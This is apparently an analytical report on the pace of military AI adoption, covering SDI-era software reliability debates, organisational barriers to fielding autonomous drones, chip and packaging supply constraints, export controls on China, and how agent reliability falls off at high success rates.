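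Parnas wrote that he could not build the system even with unlimited resources, and added, "I don't expect the next 20 years of research to change that fact". Other critics were almost as pessimistic. *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, published in Scientific American that December, suggested that reliable software for the purpose might be impossible.

### The panel's reply, and what became of the programme

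The panel that Parnas had left disagreed with him. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) concluded that the necessary software could be built with technology that could be developed "within the next several years". The panel agreed with Parnas that software faced firm limits of complexity and reliability, and that nobody could test the whole defence short of a war. It proposed changing the defence to make the software manageable. SDI's contractors had designed their systems around sensors and weapons, and had treated battle management as something to add later, at under 5% of the cost.

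The panel preferred small groups of satellites that would fight largely on their own. Tight coordination, which stops two weapons from firing at the same missile, would improve performance by only about 20%. Without it, engineers could test a few parts and infer how the whole system would behave. The Eastport Study Group compared this inference to the way planners gain confidence in America's own missiles. If a missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, they can expect about four-fifths of such missiles to work, because one missile's malfunction doesn't generally cause another's. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* defended the programme on similar grounds, arguing that if many small computers ran separate software, one failure would not bring down the rest.

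This reply depends on failures being independent. Suppose a defence has 100 satellites, each of which works 80% of the time. If they fail independently, about 80 will work in any battle, and the chance that fewer than 70 do is below 1%. Now suppose that all 100 contain the same wrong assumption about decoys, which makes them all fail in one battle out of five. The average is still 80, but the country has no defence in those battles. Tests of one satellite at a time could give the same 80% in both cases. Splitting up the software protects against a crash that spreads, but not against a mistake that every copy shares.

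The panel also recommended simulating very large numbers of battles. This would catch many bugs, but simulated decoys behave as their designers expect, so simulation doesn't remove the problem of an unknown enemy.

Parnas and the panel disagreed partly about how good the defence had to be. Parnas judged it against Reagan's request, while the panel expected early versions only to stop enough warheads to make Soviet planners unsure that an attack would succeed. A defence that let many warheads through could still meet the panel's standard.

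Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the question three years later. Its advisory board included both Parnas and Charles Seitz, a member of the Eastport panel. *SDI* (1988), the resulting report, called dependable software "a formidable challenge" because realistic testing was so difficult. By then the programme's managers planned to deploy the defence in phases. On optimistic assumptions, the first phase might be ready between 1995 and 2000 and might destroy between a few and a modest fraction of Soviet warheads.

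SDI remained a research programme and never became operational, as the political scientist Jon Lindsay notes in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023). Parnas's twenty years therefore passed without a counterexample. This is only weak support for him, because the failure to finish a programme does not show that nobody could have finished it, and the panel's loosely coordinated design was never tested.

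More modest missile defences were built. THAAD has to stop far fewer missiles, and its engineers could test it and correct its failures. Steckler notes that as late as 2020 it was failing some tests after software upgrades. This history fits Parnas's account of how military software becomes reliable.

### Which premises hold for systems that learn

Parnas had little hope that AI would help, but the AI he knew best consisted of rules of thumb that programmers collected from human experts. He found such rules inconsistent and incomplete. For parts of missile defence he saw no experts to ask, since he doubted that anyone could look at objects coasting through space and reliably pick out the warheads.

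Machine learning answers some of this. Given enough labelled examples, a network can find patterns that no expert could put into words. But nobody has examples of a decoy that the enemy has kept hidden, so the premise that the enemy is unknown still holds. The assumptions are now in the training data instead of the program, and they are harder to find there. Machine learning also doesn't give developers the confidence that a bridge engineer has. A network's output usually changes smoothly with its input, but it sometimes changes so steeply that altering a few pixels makes the network classify a tank as a truck.

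Parnas's premises about testing and repair hold for some uses but not others. They don't hold for a guidance module for cheap drones in a long war, because the module gets a realistic test every day and engineers can correct it before the next attack. But a system that advises a president during a nuclear crisis may get no realistic test before the one occasion that matters, and there may be no time to correct it. Parnas's argument applies to such a system almost unchanged, and more compute doesn't overcome it.

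The Eastport panel's reply may be weaker for learned systems than it was for the software of 1985. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a decoy that fools one drone will probably fool the others. An army could reduce the danger by running several models trained on different data, but it would have to pay for and test all of them.

### Data and judgement in war

Lindsay uses an argument from economics to revive Parnas's pessimism for modern AI. He treats current AI as cheap prediction, by which he means using stored information to fill in missing information. When a product becomes cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable, as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter. Prediction needs data and judgement, where judgement means deciding which outcomes are worth having. A program can give the probability of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much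 a person minds getting wet.

Stable institutions give companies usable data and fairly clear goals. Technical standards make data comparable, courts enforce contracts, and managers can roughly agree on what the firm wants. In war, the enemy hides and falsifies data, and generals, allies and politicians disagree about aims. Lindsay adds that the outbreak of a war is evidence of unpredictability, because if both sides had judged their strength and interests correctly, they would normally have preferred a deal to fighting. AI can need a lot of support even in peacetime. According to Steckler, Waymo's self-driving cars keep to validated roads and still rely on remote human operators in difficult situations.

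Lindsay tests war against eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell associate with successful automation. He thinks war meets only one of them fairly easily, a tolerance for error. But he says analysts should judge military tasks one at a time, and the results vary greatly from task to task. The table applies the conditions to steering a small drone over the last stretch to a target that a pilot has picked, and to choosing a brigade's course of action.

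| Condition that favours automation | Steering a drone to a chosen target | Choosing a brigade's course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Well-defined inputs and outputs | Met: camera images in, steering commands out | Not met: almost any fact may matter |
| Many recorded examples | Increasingly met in a long drone war | Not met: battles are few and differ greatly |
| Clear feedback | Usually met, if someone can see whether the drone hit | Not met: people dispute why a battle went as it did |
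| No long reasoning from background knowledge | Met | Not met |
| No need to explain the decision | Mostly met: the pilot answers for the choice of target | Not met: the commander has to justify the plan |
| Tolerance for error | High, because the drone is cheap | Low |
| A pattern that changes slowly | Not met: the enemy changes its camouflage | Not met |
| No physical skill or mobility | Partly met: software steers, but crews launch and repair | Partly met: officers visit units to see for themselves |

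The war in Ukraine has supplied much of what the middle column requires. Steckler reports that Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day and that one company sells AI guidance modules for $300 each. He cites a March 2025 report by the think tank CSIS, which found that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. The strikes remain imprecise, however. War can evidently provide data and fast feedback when armies repeat a narrow task thousands of times.

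Even in Ukraine, drone warfare still depends heavily on people. The country trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. Many units have dealt with jamming by connecting the drone to its pilot with a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the pilot in control and needs no AI. A forecast that jamming will force armies to adopt autonomy has to allow for cheaper solutions like this.

Lindsay expects enemies to respond to AI by attacking what it depends on. They can corrupt its data, or move the fighting to places and kinds of target it wasn't trained for. They can also avoid the battles that machines would win and drag the war out, harming more civilians. China is reportedly already training soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an enemy's data and exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms. If enemies adapt in these ways, a system's good results this year may be weak evidence of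 how well it will perform next year.

The need for long chains of reasoning, one of the obstacles in his argument, is weaker than it was in 2023. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell drew up their conditions before today's language models, which can complete software tasks that require such reasoning and take people many hours. The other two obstacles, the lack of clear feedback and the changing enemy, are as serious as before.

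Lindsay expects AI to do best in the parts of military life that most resemble civilian work, such as logistics, personnel, medicine and intelligence analysis. In these areas, standard forms and procedures supply the data, and people mostly agree on what counts as a good result. He also expects AI to make armies more dependent on people, because someone has to keep supplying the data and decide what to do when the situation changes.

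### Why organisations may set the date

Even when a system works and the task suits it, its arrival depends on the organisation that is supposed to use it. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, explains the timing with his adoption-capacity theory. In Steckler's summary, adoption speed depends on money and on how much an organisation has to change internally to use the technology at scale. On this view, a cheap drone could spread slowly if it threatens helicopter pilots' careers, while a costly tool that fits existing jobs could spread quickly.

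Jeffrey Ding, also a political scientist, criticises what he calls the innovation fallacy, the belief that military advantage comes from inventing a technology. He argues that advantage depends on the capacity to spread the technology. His argument counts against the claim that a lead of a few months in AI could be decisive. If armies need about five years to absorb a new model, a three-month lead in building it matters much less than a difference in how fast they absorb it.

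Building on both, Steckler groups the obstacles to AI in the US military into eight barriers, using autonomous drones as his case study. His best-documented example concerns culture and comes from Army aviation, where he served as an officer. In Iraq in 2006, an Army task force paired Apache helicopters with drones, and its commander said the share of successful missions rose from 80% to as much as 95%. From 2014 the Army tried to make such pairing routine, but it chose the Shadow, an ageing drone that was slow to launch and couldn't fly in wind and rain that Apaches could handle.

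Some units left their Shadows at home when they deployed. The Army kept the programme until 2025, spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it, and was still publishing papers praising it months after announcing its end. Steckler's squadron won an award as the Army's best aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing. Steckler concludes that the military resists a new method at first but, once committed, sticks with it even when it fails.

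The other seven barriers are more mixed:

- **Technical problems.** A drone that can do without its pilot needs capable models on board, and small drones have little room for the computers and batteries to run them.
- **Bureaucracy.** The Pentagon's Replicator programme, which delivered hundreds of drones where it had promised thousands, split responsibility for one armed drone between an office for the aircraft and another for its munition.
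- **Politics.** For more than a decade, congressional committees have stopped the Air Force from retiring its Global Hawk drone and spending the money on one better suited to jamming.
- **Industry.** One manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive", because weapons there can't freely use Chinese components.
- **Testing.** A system has to prove itself under realistic conditions, and in May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74%.
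- **Integration.** During fighting with Yemen's Houthi movement in 2024, a US warship's captain postponed an AI software update because he was unsure about relying on it in combat.
- **Oversight.** Pilots recall waiting about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s.

Some of these delays protect reliability. The captain was probably right to refuse an unfamiliar update during a fight, and Steckler wants the Pentagon to expand its testing instead of cutting it.

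Steckler's evidence is stronger on how common delays are than on how long the next one will last. He studies one country, and he calls autonomous drones one of the hardest cases. The same military took twelve years to replace a fitness test and less than a year to get the LUCAS attack drone into combat. Adoption-capacity theory suggests a reason for the difference, since LUCAS gave commanders another weapon to fire, while pairing helicopters with drones required pilots to change how they fought. Forecasters can therefore ask whose job a system would change before they ask how good the model is.

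### Whether a major war would remove the barriers

Defenders of early dates can point out that armies change quickly when they have to, and Steckler largely agrees. He expects that in a total war between the United States and an equal such as China, political obstacles would be among the first to fall, with bureaucratic ones soon after. Within weeks of Pearl Harbor, the government set up a War Production Board with power to redirect industry. Cultural obstacles would take longer to fall. Ukraine's leaders resisted small piloted drones as too primitive until losses at the front changed their minds.

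Industry would be slower. Even with money and urgency, the country couldn't immediately get the batteries, rare earth minerals and basic chips that it doesn't know how to produce in quantity or depends on China for. The hardest technical problems might also remain unsolved, and commanders would still refuse equipment that endangered their own troops too much. Steckler therefore expects large numbers of cheap, simple systems rather than the most advanced autonomous ones.

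Training and integration would take time even for proven weapons. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine. The first arrived in August 2024, and Ukraine had crashes linked to pilot error and needed several more months before it could fly them consistently. The United States had two years to prepare before it joined the Second World War, but it still rushed the B-29 bomber into production so early that engine trouble destroyed more of the aircraft than enemy fire did. Steckler concludes that a war might lower most of the barriers, but too late to affect its own outcome.

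Whether it would be too late depends on how long the war lasts. A war that lasted four years, as Ukraine's has, would leave time to redesign drones many times, while one decided in six weeks would be fought with whatever the forces already had. Because a single shock would lower several barriers at once, adoption could come in a sudden burst after years of little change, a pattern that a smooth curve would miss.

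### The reply from the scaling side

Supporters of scaling can object that drones are the wrong example for AI that does planning and analysis. A new language model needs no new airframe, and an armed force can deliver it to thousands of users over a network. Steckler himself says that software-only tools are simpler to build and scale, cheaper to test and, when they aren't lethal, subject to lighter oversight. He cites a National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency official who said computer vision had raised targeting from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000. Adding Anthropic's Claude to the Maven targeting system raised the figure to 5,000. But Claude could use connections and habits that people had spent years building around Maven. The figures also measure speed, not how many of the 5,000 targets were correct.

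Aschenbrenner's more ambitious reply is that capable models will do the integration themselves. This seems plausible for part of the work. In Ukraine, engineers spend hours making new AI software run on drones of different makes, and models have improved fastest at this sort of programming. A model could also draft contracts, training manuals and test plans. If it did these jobs well, better AI would shorten the delays in integrating it, and extrapolating from past programmes would give dates that are too late.

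But several of Steckler's barriers have little to do with a shortage of skilled labour. A model can write the case for retiring the Global Hawk, but Congress still controls the money. It can explain an update to a ship's captain, who then has to decide whether to believe it. People making these decisions need evidence that the system works, and greater capability alone doesn't provide it. So the reply is more convincing for office work than for decisions that risk lives.

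Ukraine relies on Western cloud services, its own data centres and small computing sites near the front to run its military software. Steckler reports that this network is already straining as the army uses more AI for targeting and coordination. The Pentagon has asked for $4.2 billion for its own AI infrastructure, but Congress had not approved the money when Steckler wrote in August 2026.

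## The case that chip supply sets the pace

The Pentagon's planned data centres, the computing sites near Ukraine's front and the companies that train frontier models all need processors. A forecaster who extends the compute trend assumes that manufacturers can make enough of them every year. Yet about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the kind that do the calculating, come from Taiwan, according to Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). If the factories can't keep up, a developer has to wait for chips even with the money and the method for a larger training run.

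### One accelerator, from design to power supply

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the calculations that AI models require. Nvidia, the American company that dominates this market, designs its Blackwell accelerators but owns no chip factory, so it depends on a foundry to make them. It can't easily change foundries when one is full because, as Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* notes, getting a chip to work on a new manufacturing process takes years.

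The factory, called a fab, prints the design onto a silicon disc called a wafer. This step is lithography, and the finest patterns require machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's finance chief said in July that he foresaw no bottlenecks to the company's expansion. By October, on the next call, he described equipment supply as tight, according to Wallstreetcn. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* says that deliveries of chipmaking equipment used to take three to six months and now take as long as eight, and that TSMC has stopped haggling over prices to get its machines on time.

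TSMC then builds the chip's circuits on the wafer, layer by layer. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, estimates that a new factory takes two to three years to build. Developing the technology and the product, preparing the factory and reaching high-volume production take more than five years. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) quoted him in June as saying that "customer demand has outstripped what we can supply".

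Fabs also need materials that come from very few places. Qatar produced 34% of the world's helium until the war with Iran halted production there, and Chinese companies supply almost all gallium and germanium. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) cites a Reuters report that TSMC is looking for equipment with fewer rare-earth parts, in case China restricts exports.

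A processor this fast would spend much of its time waiting for data from ordinary memory. Blackwell therefore combines two large processor chips with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips piled on top of one another to deliver data faster. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM, and a new memory fab takes years to build. In October 2025 SK Hynix said it had already sold its entire output for 2026. A year later Samsung forecast that its quarterly operating profit would rise more than 780%, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter*. Samsung sells many other products, but a jump that large is consistent with a severe memory shortage.

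Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory chips into one working accelerator. TSMC dominates this step too. Its process, CoWoS, sets the chips side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon that carries the wiring between them. In July Wei called this capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). TSMC is reportedly considering a price rise of up to 20%. Testing also slows output. A Blackwell reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as the previous generation did, and its successor, Rubin, could take up to seven times as long.

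Companies such as Foxconn and Quanta, both Taiwanese, assemble the accelerators into servers. Assembly lines are easier to add than fabs. In January Wei said racks and cooling systems looked fine, but an analyst on the October call mentioned a shortage of the lasers that connect servers.

The servers finally go to a data centre, usually one owned by a large American cloud company, which has to supply them with electricity. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* quotes LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman as saying that buyers of power transformers may have to wait until 2029. He adds that builders have started work on only about 5 of the 16 gigawatts of data centres they have announced.

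### Which shortage matters most

People in the industry disagree about which of these shortages limits AI in 2026. A shortage is the limiting one if relieving it alone would put more accelerators to work.

Wei thinks the limit is his own company, TSMC. In January he said cloud companies had told him that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck" and that he should fix it before turning to anything else. They said they had started work on their power supply five or six years earlier. TSMC has since sent its own teams to check construction and power at American data centres, and in October it said the results were good. Hoffman thinks electrical transformers hold back American expansion more than chips do. But TechSoda got his figures second-hand, and a company that can't get power at one site can sometimes send its chips to another.

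Prices support Wei's view. TSMC is reportedly considering increases of 5–10% for advanced wafers in 2027, on top of the increase for packaging, and Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs* notes that more expensive memory has already pushed up the price of Apple's products. If electricity were the tighter limit everywhere, finished accelerators would pile up in warehouses and chipmakers would struggle to charge more. So chips probably limit total computing capacity, while electricity limits it in particular places.

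It is harder to say whether wafers, memory or packaging is the scarcest. An accelerator needs all three, so a manufacturer that expands one soon runs short of another. Packaging has the clearest numbers. Tom's Hardware cites estimates that put TSMC's packaging capacity at just over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027. Asianet Newsable cites a Taiwanese newspaper that gives more than 130,000 and 200,000. On these figures, capacity in 2027 would be roughly 1.5 to 2.1 times its 2026 level.

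The compute behind the largest training runs has been growing four- to sixfold a year. If packaging capacity at most doubles each year, the rest of the growth, a factor of roughly two to four, has to come from other sources. Better designs get more calculation out of each wafer, and developers can train for longer. The biggest developers can also take a larger share of the world's accelerators, but only until they have most of them. Limited packaging capacity is the best reason to doubt that compute will keep growing at its past rate, and it would apply even without a war or an embargo.

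### Why the leading foundry builds less than its customers want

TSMC could have started building earlier. Stratechery points out that the company's yearly investment hardly grew after 2021 and fell in 2023 and 2024, even though ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and its customers' customers were spending heavily. Because fabs take years to build, that caution contributed to today's shortage.

Stratechery argues that TSMC is cautious about building fabs because it carries the risk of a slump. Suppose a fab costs $20 billion, spread over five years. TSMC then bears $4 billion a year whether the fab is full or empty. It takes the loss if demand collapses, but its customers lose most of the extra sales if demand booms and TSMC has built too little. A foundry with a strong rival would build more anyway, for fear of losing customers. TSMC has no such rival at present, so it can wait until it is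 sure of demand.

Stratechery's argument seems right about TSMC's incentives, but the company's spending record doesn't prove it. TSMC would have invested just as little if it had simply failed to foresee the boom. TSMC has also changed course since Stratechery made the argument in January. At that time it planned to invest $52–56 billion in 2026, about a third more than in 2025. It has since raised the figure to $60–64 billion, about 50% more than in 2025, and has nearly 20 plants under way worldwide. Wallstreetcn quotes Wei as saying he has no intention of leaving business to others.

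Wei admitted in January that he was "very nervous" about the investment, and he has some reason to be. Shares in AI companies have fallen since early October, and prominent people have called on the leading laboratories to slow down. An analyst told AFP, in a story carried by The Straits Times, that chipmakers "would feel it quickly" if their largest buyers slowed down.

Construction time matters more than the motive for forecasting a date. Wei said the 2026 budget was meant for 2028 and 2029, and would add almost nothing to supply in 2026 and only a little in 2027. Until 2028, TSMC can get more out of existing fabs, for example by converting older production lines, but it can't add many new ones. New competitors won't arrive sooner. Elon Musk's proposed Terafab aims for volume production in the second half of 2028, a schedule Musk himself calls uncertain. A forecast that needs far more chips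 in 2027 than TSMC now plans is therefore unlikely to come true, however much money buyers have.

### What Arizona makes, and what it will make

TSMC announced its first fab in Phoenix, Arizona, in May 2020 and began building it in April 2021, according to Republic World's *Trump to Break Ground on TSMC’s Arizona Expansion*. The fab now makes 4-nanometre chips (a smaller number means a newer generation of technology). Its products include Nvidia's Blackwell, as KJZZ's *Trump is expected to visit TSMC's Phoenix campus* (2026) reports, and the site's customers also include Apple, AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm.

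But Arizona doesn't yet make complete accelerators. Stratechery noted in January that chips made there had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging and testing.

TSMC and the American company Amkor have signed a ten-year agreement to expand advanced packaging in Arizona, according to *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona* (Chen, 2026). Another American company, GlobalFoundries, is to make interposers for TSMC in the United States. Interposers are only one part of the package, so the GlobalFoundries contract alone won't end the dependence.

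In July TSMC raised its planned American investment by $100 billion, to $265 billion. Republic World reports 12 proposed fabs and packaging plants at the Phoenix site. The dates below come from Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks*.

| Project | Position in late 2026 | Next date |
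|---|---|---|
| First Arizona fab (4 nm) | In production | None |
| Second Arizona fab (3 nm) | Building finished, equipment going in | Volume production in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third Arizona fab | Not yet equipped | Equipment in September 2027, output from 2028 at the earliest |
| Fourth Arizona fab | Site preparation began by July 2026 | No production date announced |
| Fifth phase in Arizona | Not started | Groundbreaking on 4 December 2026 |
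| GlobalFoundries interposers | Contract signed | Production grows from the first half of 2028 |
| Texas fab (2 nm or better) | Proposal only | First output in 2031, full operation in 2032 |

The 2028 date for the third fab comes from United Daily News's report on the October call, and the groundbreaking date comes from The Korea Times' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for high-stakes expansion* (2026).

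These plans reduce dependence on Taiwan slowly, partly because Taiwan's own chip industry keeps advancing. TSMC has made 2-nanometre chips there in volume since late 2025, six years before the Texas fab would, and it is building 13 more plants on the island. The Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term. Taiwan has called a 40% shift of capacity "impossible". The target also concerns factories that make processors, so even if the United States met it, the country would need enough packaging and memory to turn those processors into accelerators.

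### Three kinds of military demand

Chip shortages affect armed forces differently depending on what they want the chips for.

Companies own the clusters that train frontier models, and armed forces use the results. If Anthropic or OpenAI has to wait a year for accelerators, the Pentagon probably waits a year for the model. The global chip shortage therefore fully affects the military's access to these models, and the military can do little about it because it is a small customer. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US trade body, has put government purchases, which include military ones, at roughly 1–2% of world chip sales in recent years. TSMC doesn't list defence among its markets. In the third quarter of 2026, 68% of its revenue came from high-performance computing, the category that includes AI, and 21% from smartphones.

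Armed forces also need secure data centres in which to run finished models on secret information. These centres need far fewer chips than the industry as a whole uses. Suppose the Pentagon wants 20,000 accelerators, and each wafer on a packaging line yields 15 of them. It would need about 1,330 wafers, which is just over 1% of one month's output at the lower estimate for 2026, or about nine hours of production. American law also allows the Pentagon to put its orders ahead of commercial ones at American suppliers.

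So the global chip shortage shouldn't delay such a centre for long if the government is willing to pay. Getting congressional funding, a secure building and enough electricity could easily take longer. The $4.2 billion that the Pentagon has requested for AI infrastructure equals about 9% of TSMC's revenue for a single quarter. Military demand for chips would grow, however, if every headquarters ran many AI agents all day.

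Weapons use yet another kind of chip. Nvidia's Jetson boards are the leading choice for models that run on board a drone. Steckler reports that investigators have found them in both Ukrainian and Russian drones, and that Russia buys them through grey-market dealers. The quantities needed are large but manageable. If Ukraine put a $300 guidance module in each of the roughly 9,000 drones it uses a day, it would need about 3.3 million modules a year, at a cost of just under $1 billion.

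A drone also needs many simpler chips for flight control, radio and sensors, which are made on older production lines. Steckler judges that China is on track to control the world market for these chips. TSMC is unlikely to prevent this. Wei said in July that demand for most ordinary older chips was "not that strong", and that TSMC would concentrate on more valuable kinds, such as image sensors. That is sensible for TSMC, but it leaves more of the cheap end of the market to Chinese manufacturers. American drone makers could then be short of basic motor controllers even if they had plenty of AI processors.

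Weapons makers also compete with the AI industry for parts other than chips. A company that builds unmanned ships told Steckler that it competes with data-centre builders for engines, because Caterpillar makes the same engines for ships and backup generators.

### How export controls change the date for China's forces

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Dutch government doesn't let ASML sell extreme ultraviolet machines to China. Chinese foundries can still make fairly advanced chips by exposing each layer several times with older machines, but this is slower and spoils more of the chips. Controls on high-bandwidth memory are another obstacle.

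How much this delays China depends on the gap in compute. If the largest training runs grow by a factor *g* each year and Chinese developers have 1/*r* of the compute of American ones, they are log *r* / log *g* years behind. With a fifth of the compute and growth of four- to sixfold a year, the delay is 0.9 to 1.2 years. With a twentieth, it is 1.7 to 2.2 years. Even a very large gap in chips may therefore mean a fairly short delay, though these shares are only illustrations and the formula ignores differences in skill.

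The delay gets longer if the controls also slow the growth of Chinese compute. If Chinese compute triples each year while American compute grows fivefold, a fivefold gap becomes a 23-fold gap after three years. This is the better argument for controls on manufacturing equipment, because they limit how fast China can expand its own supply.

American policy has not been consistent. In January 2026 the government moved to allow Nvidia to sell China its H200, an accelerator from the generation before Blackwell. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called this "crazy" and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Stratechery supports the sales, and would even let Chinese companies such as Huawei order chips from TSMC, so that China depends on American designs and Taiwanese factories. But it would ban sales of chipmaking equipment to Chinese fabs. Both sides therefore think China's ability to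 make its own chips matters, but they disagree about whether selling it finished chips slows that effort or just gives China more compute.

Export controls on chips delay some of China's military AI more than the rest. They probably have the most effect on frontier models, and so on any planning or strategic system built on one. A secure data centre for the Chinese army needs few enough accelerators that the army could get them from domestic production, stocks or smugglers. Russia has obtained Jetson boards despite export controls, which shows that small quantities get through.

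The controls matter least for drones, where China has the stronger position, with over 80% of the world market. China can also impose its own controls. Its exports of germanium to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024. American controls might therefore delay a Chinese campaign planner by a year or two but have almost no effect on when China has a drone that steers itself to its target.

### Whether better algorithms make up for scarce chips

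People who expect early dates have a strong objection to this argument. Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute, so a chip shortage need not limit capability. METR found an acceleration at Anthropic that faster growth in training compute did not cause, which supports the objection.

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They compared more than 200 results from models published between 2012 and 2023, and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text had halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months). They also found that growth in compute had contributed more to progress over the period than better algorithms had.

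These figures allow a rough test of the objection. If compute grows fivefold a year and the compute required halves every 8 months, developers would achieve an improvement equal to a hundredfold increase in compute in about 21 months. If their compute stopped growing, better algorithms alone would take about 53 months, with a range of 33 to 93 months across the confidence interval for the halving time. Progress would continue, but the forecast date would slip by one to six years. No one expects supply to stop growing in peacetime, so the real delay from today's shortages should be much smaller.

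The gains may also be smaller for the models that fit on a drone. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested many of the same innovations separately. Most of the total gain came from changes that help more as models get larger, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. For small models, the innovations could account for less than a hundredfold gain over the 11 years, which means the compute needed halved every 20 months at best. An army hoping to fit a better model onto last year's chip should probably not plan on the 8-month figure.

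Algorithmic progress also requires chips. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and at Anthropic they increasingly rely on AI, which needs additional chips to run. A severe chip shortage would therefore slow the algorithmic research that could help offset it.

Greater efficiency may not reduce demand for chips. Wei told investors in October that more efficient open models would bring in more users and raise demand for advanced chips. Similarly, if a planning model cost a tenth as much to run, a general who had wanted it for one headquarters might order it for every battalion.

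## Does more compute make systems reliable enough for war?

Even if the chips arrive on time and models keep getting more capable, an armed force still has to know how often a system will fail. Small error rates add up quickly over a long task. If a task has 100 steps that must all go right, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). At 99.9% per step, it completes the task about 90% of the time. To complete 99% of such tasks, it can fail at only about one step in 10,000.

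This calculation assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail. A system that makes a mistake at one step in a hundred, but notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, is as reliable as one that gets 99.9% of steps right first time. Better error correction could therefore raise reliability greatly, but only where something reveals the error. An agent gets an error message when its program crashes, but if a staff plan wrongly assumes that the enemy will leave a bridge undefended, nobody finds out until the battalion reaches the river.

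### From a 50% horizon to a 99% horizon

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied similar reasoning to METR's time horizons. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in a skilled person's working time. The agent's 50% horizon is then its half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

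On this model, the horizon at any success rate *p* follows from the 50% horizon:

*T*ₚ = *T*₅₀ × ln(*p*) / ln(0.5)

A 12-hour horizon at a 50% success rate implies a horizon of about 3.9 hours at 80%, 10 minutes at 99% and 1 minute at 99.9%. Each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten. Ord calculates that if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does, and the 99.9% horizon about six years after. If they double every four months, the delays are about two and three years.

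Measured horizons have fallen short of this model's predictions. METR reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on its original task set (the 320 minutes it published later came from the larger set). From that figure, the model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, a LessWrong forum discussion, quotes METR's explanation that Opus did unusually well on the longer tasks, so its success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. Its 50% horizon was the highest METR had published, but its 80% horizon was slightly below the 32 minutes of an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the record brought no gain for someone who needed a dependable system.

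Opus 4.5 is an extreme case of a wider pattern. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while Ord's model predicts a factor of about three. But the exact figures for Opus deserve little weight. METR's 95% confidence interval for its 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Its 80% horizon falls between 2 and 30 minutes, a range where Fithian found that task length hardly affects difficulty, so a small improvement on those tasks could change the 80% horizon a lot.

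In February 2026, Ord gave up the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, to METR's data. The Weibull's extra parameter, *k*, describes how the risk of failure changes during a task. The risk is constant if *k* is 1 and falls if *k* is below 1. Hamilton estimated *k* at about 0.6 for most AI models and 0.37 for people. For a given 50% horizon, a lower *k* means more success on very long tasks but more failure on short ones.

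The table shows what three curves imply for an agent with a 12-hour horizon. The middle column uses the type of curve METR uses and assumes the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's type of curve | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 3 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 7 minutes | 37 seconds |
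| 99.9% | 1 minute | 43 seconds | Under 1 second |

The curves give fairly similar horizons at 80% reliability, where METR has data, but very different ones at 99%, where it has almost none. Ord notes that in Hamilton's fits, the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as that of METR's curve, and that the data don't favour either curve. He calls such horizons "deeply uncertain". A factor of 20 shifts a forecast by 17 months if horizons double every four months, and by 30 months if they double every seven.

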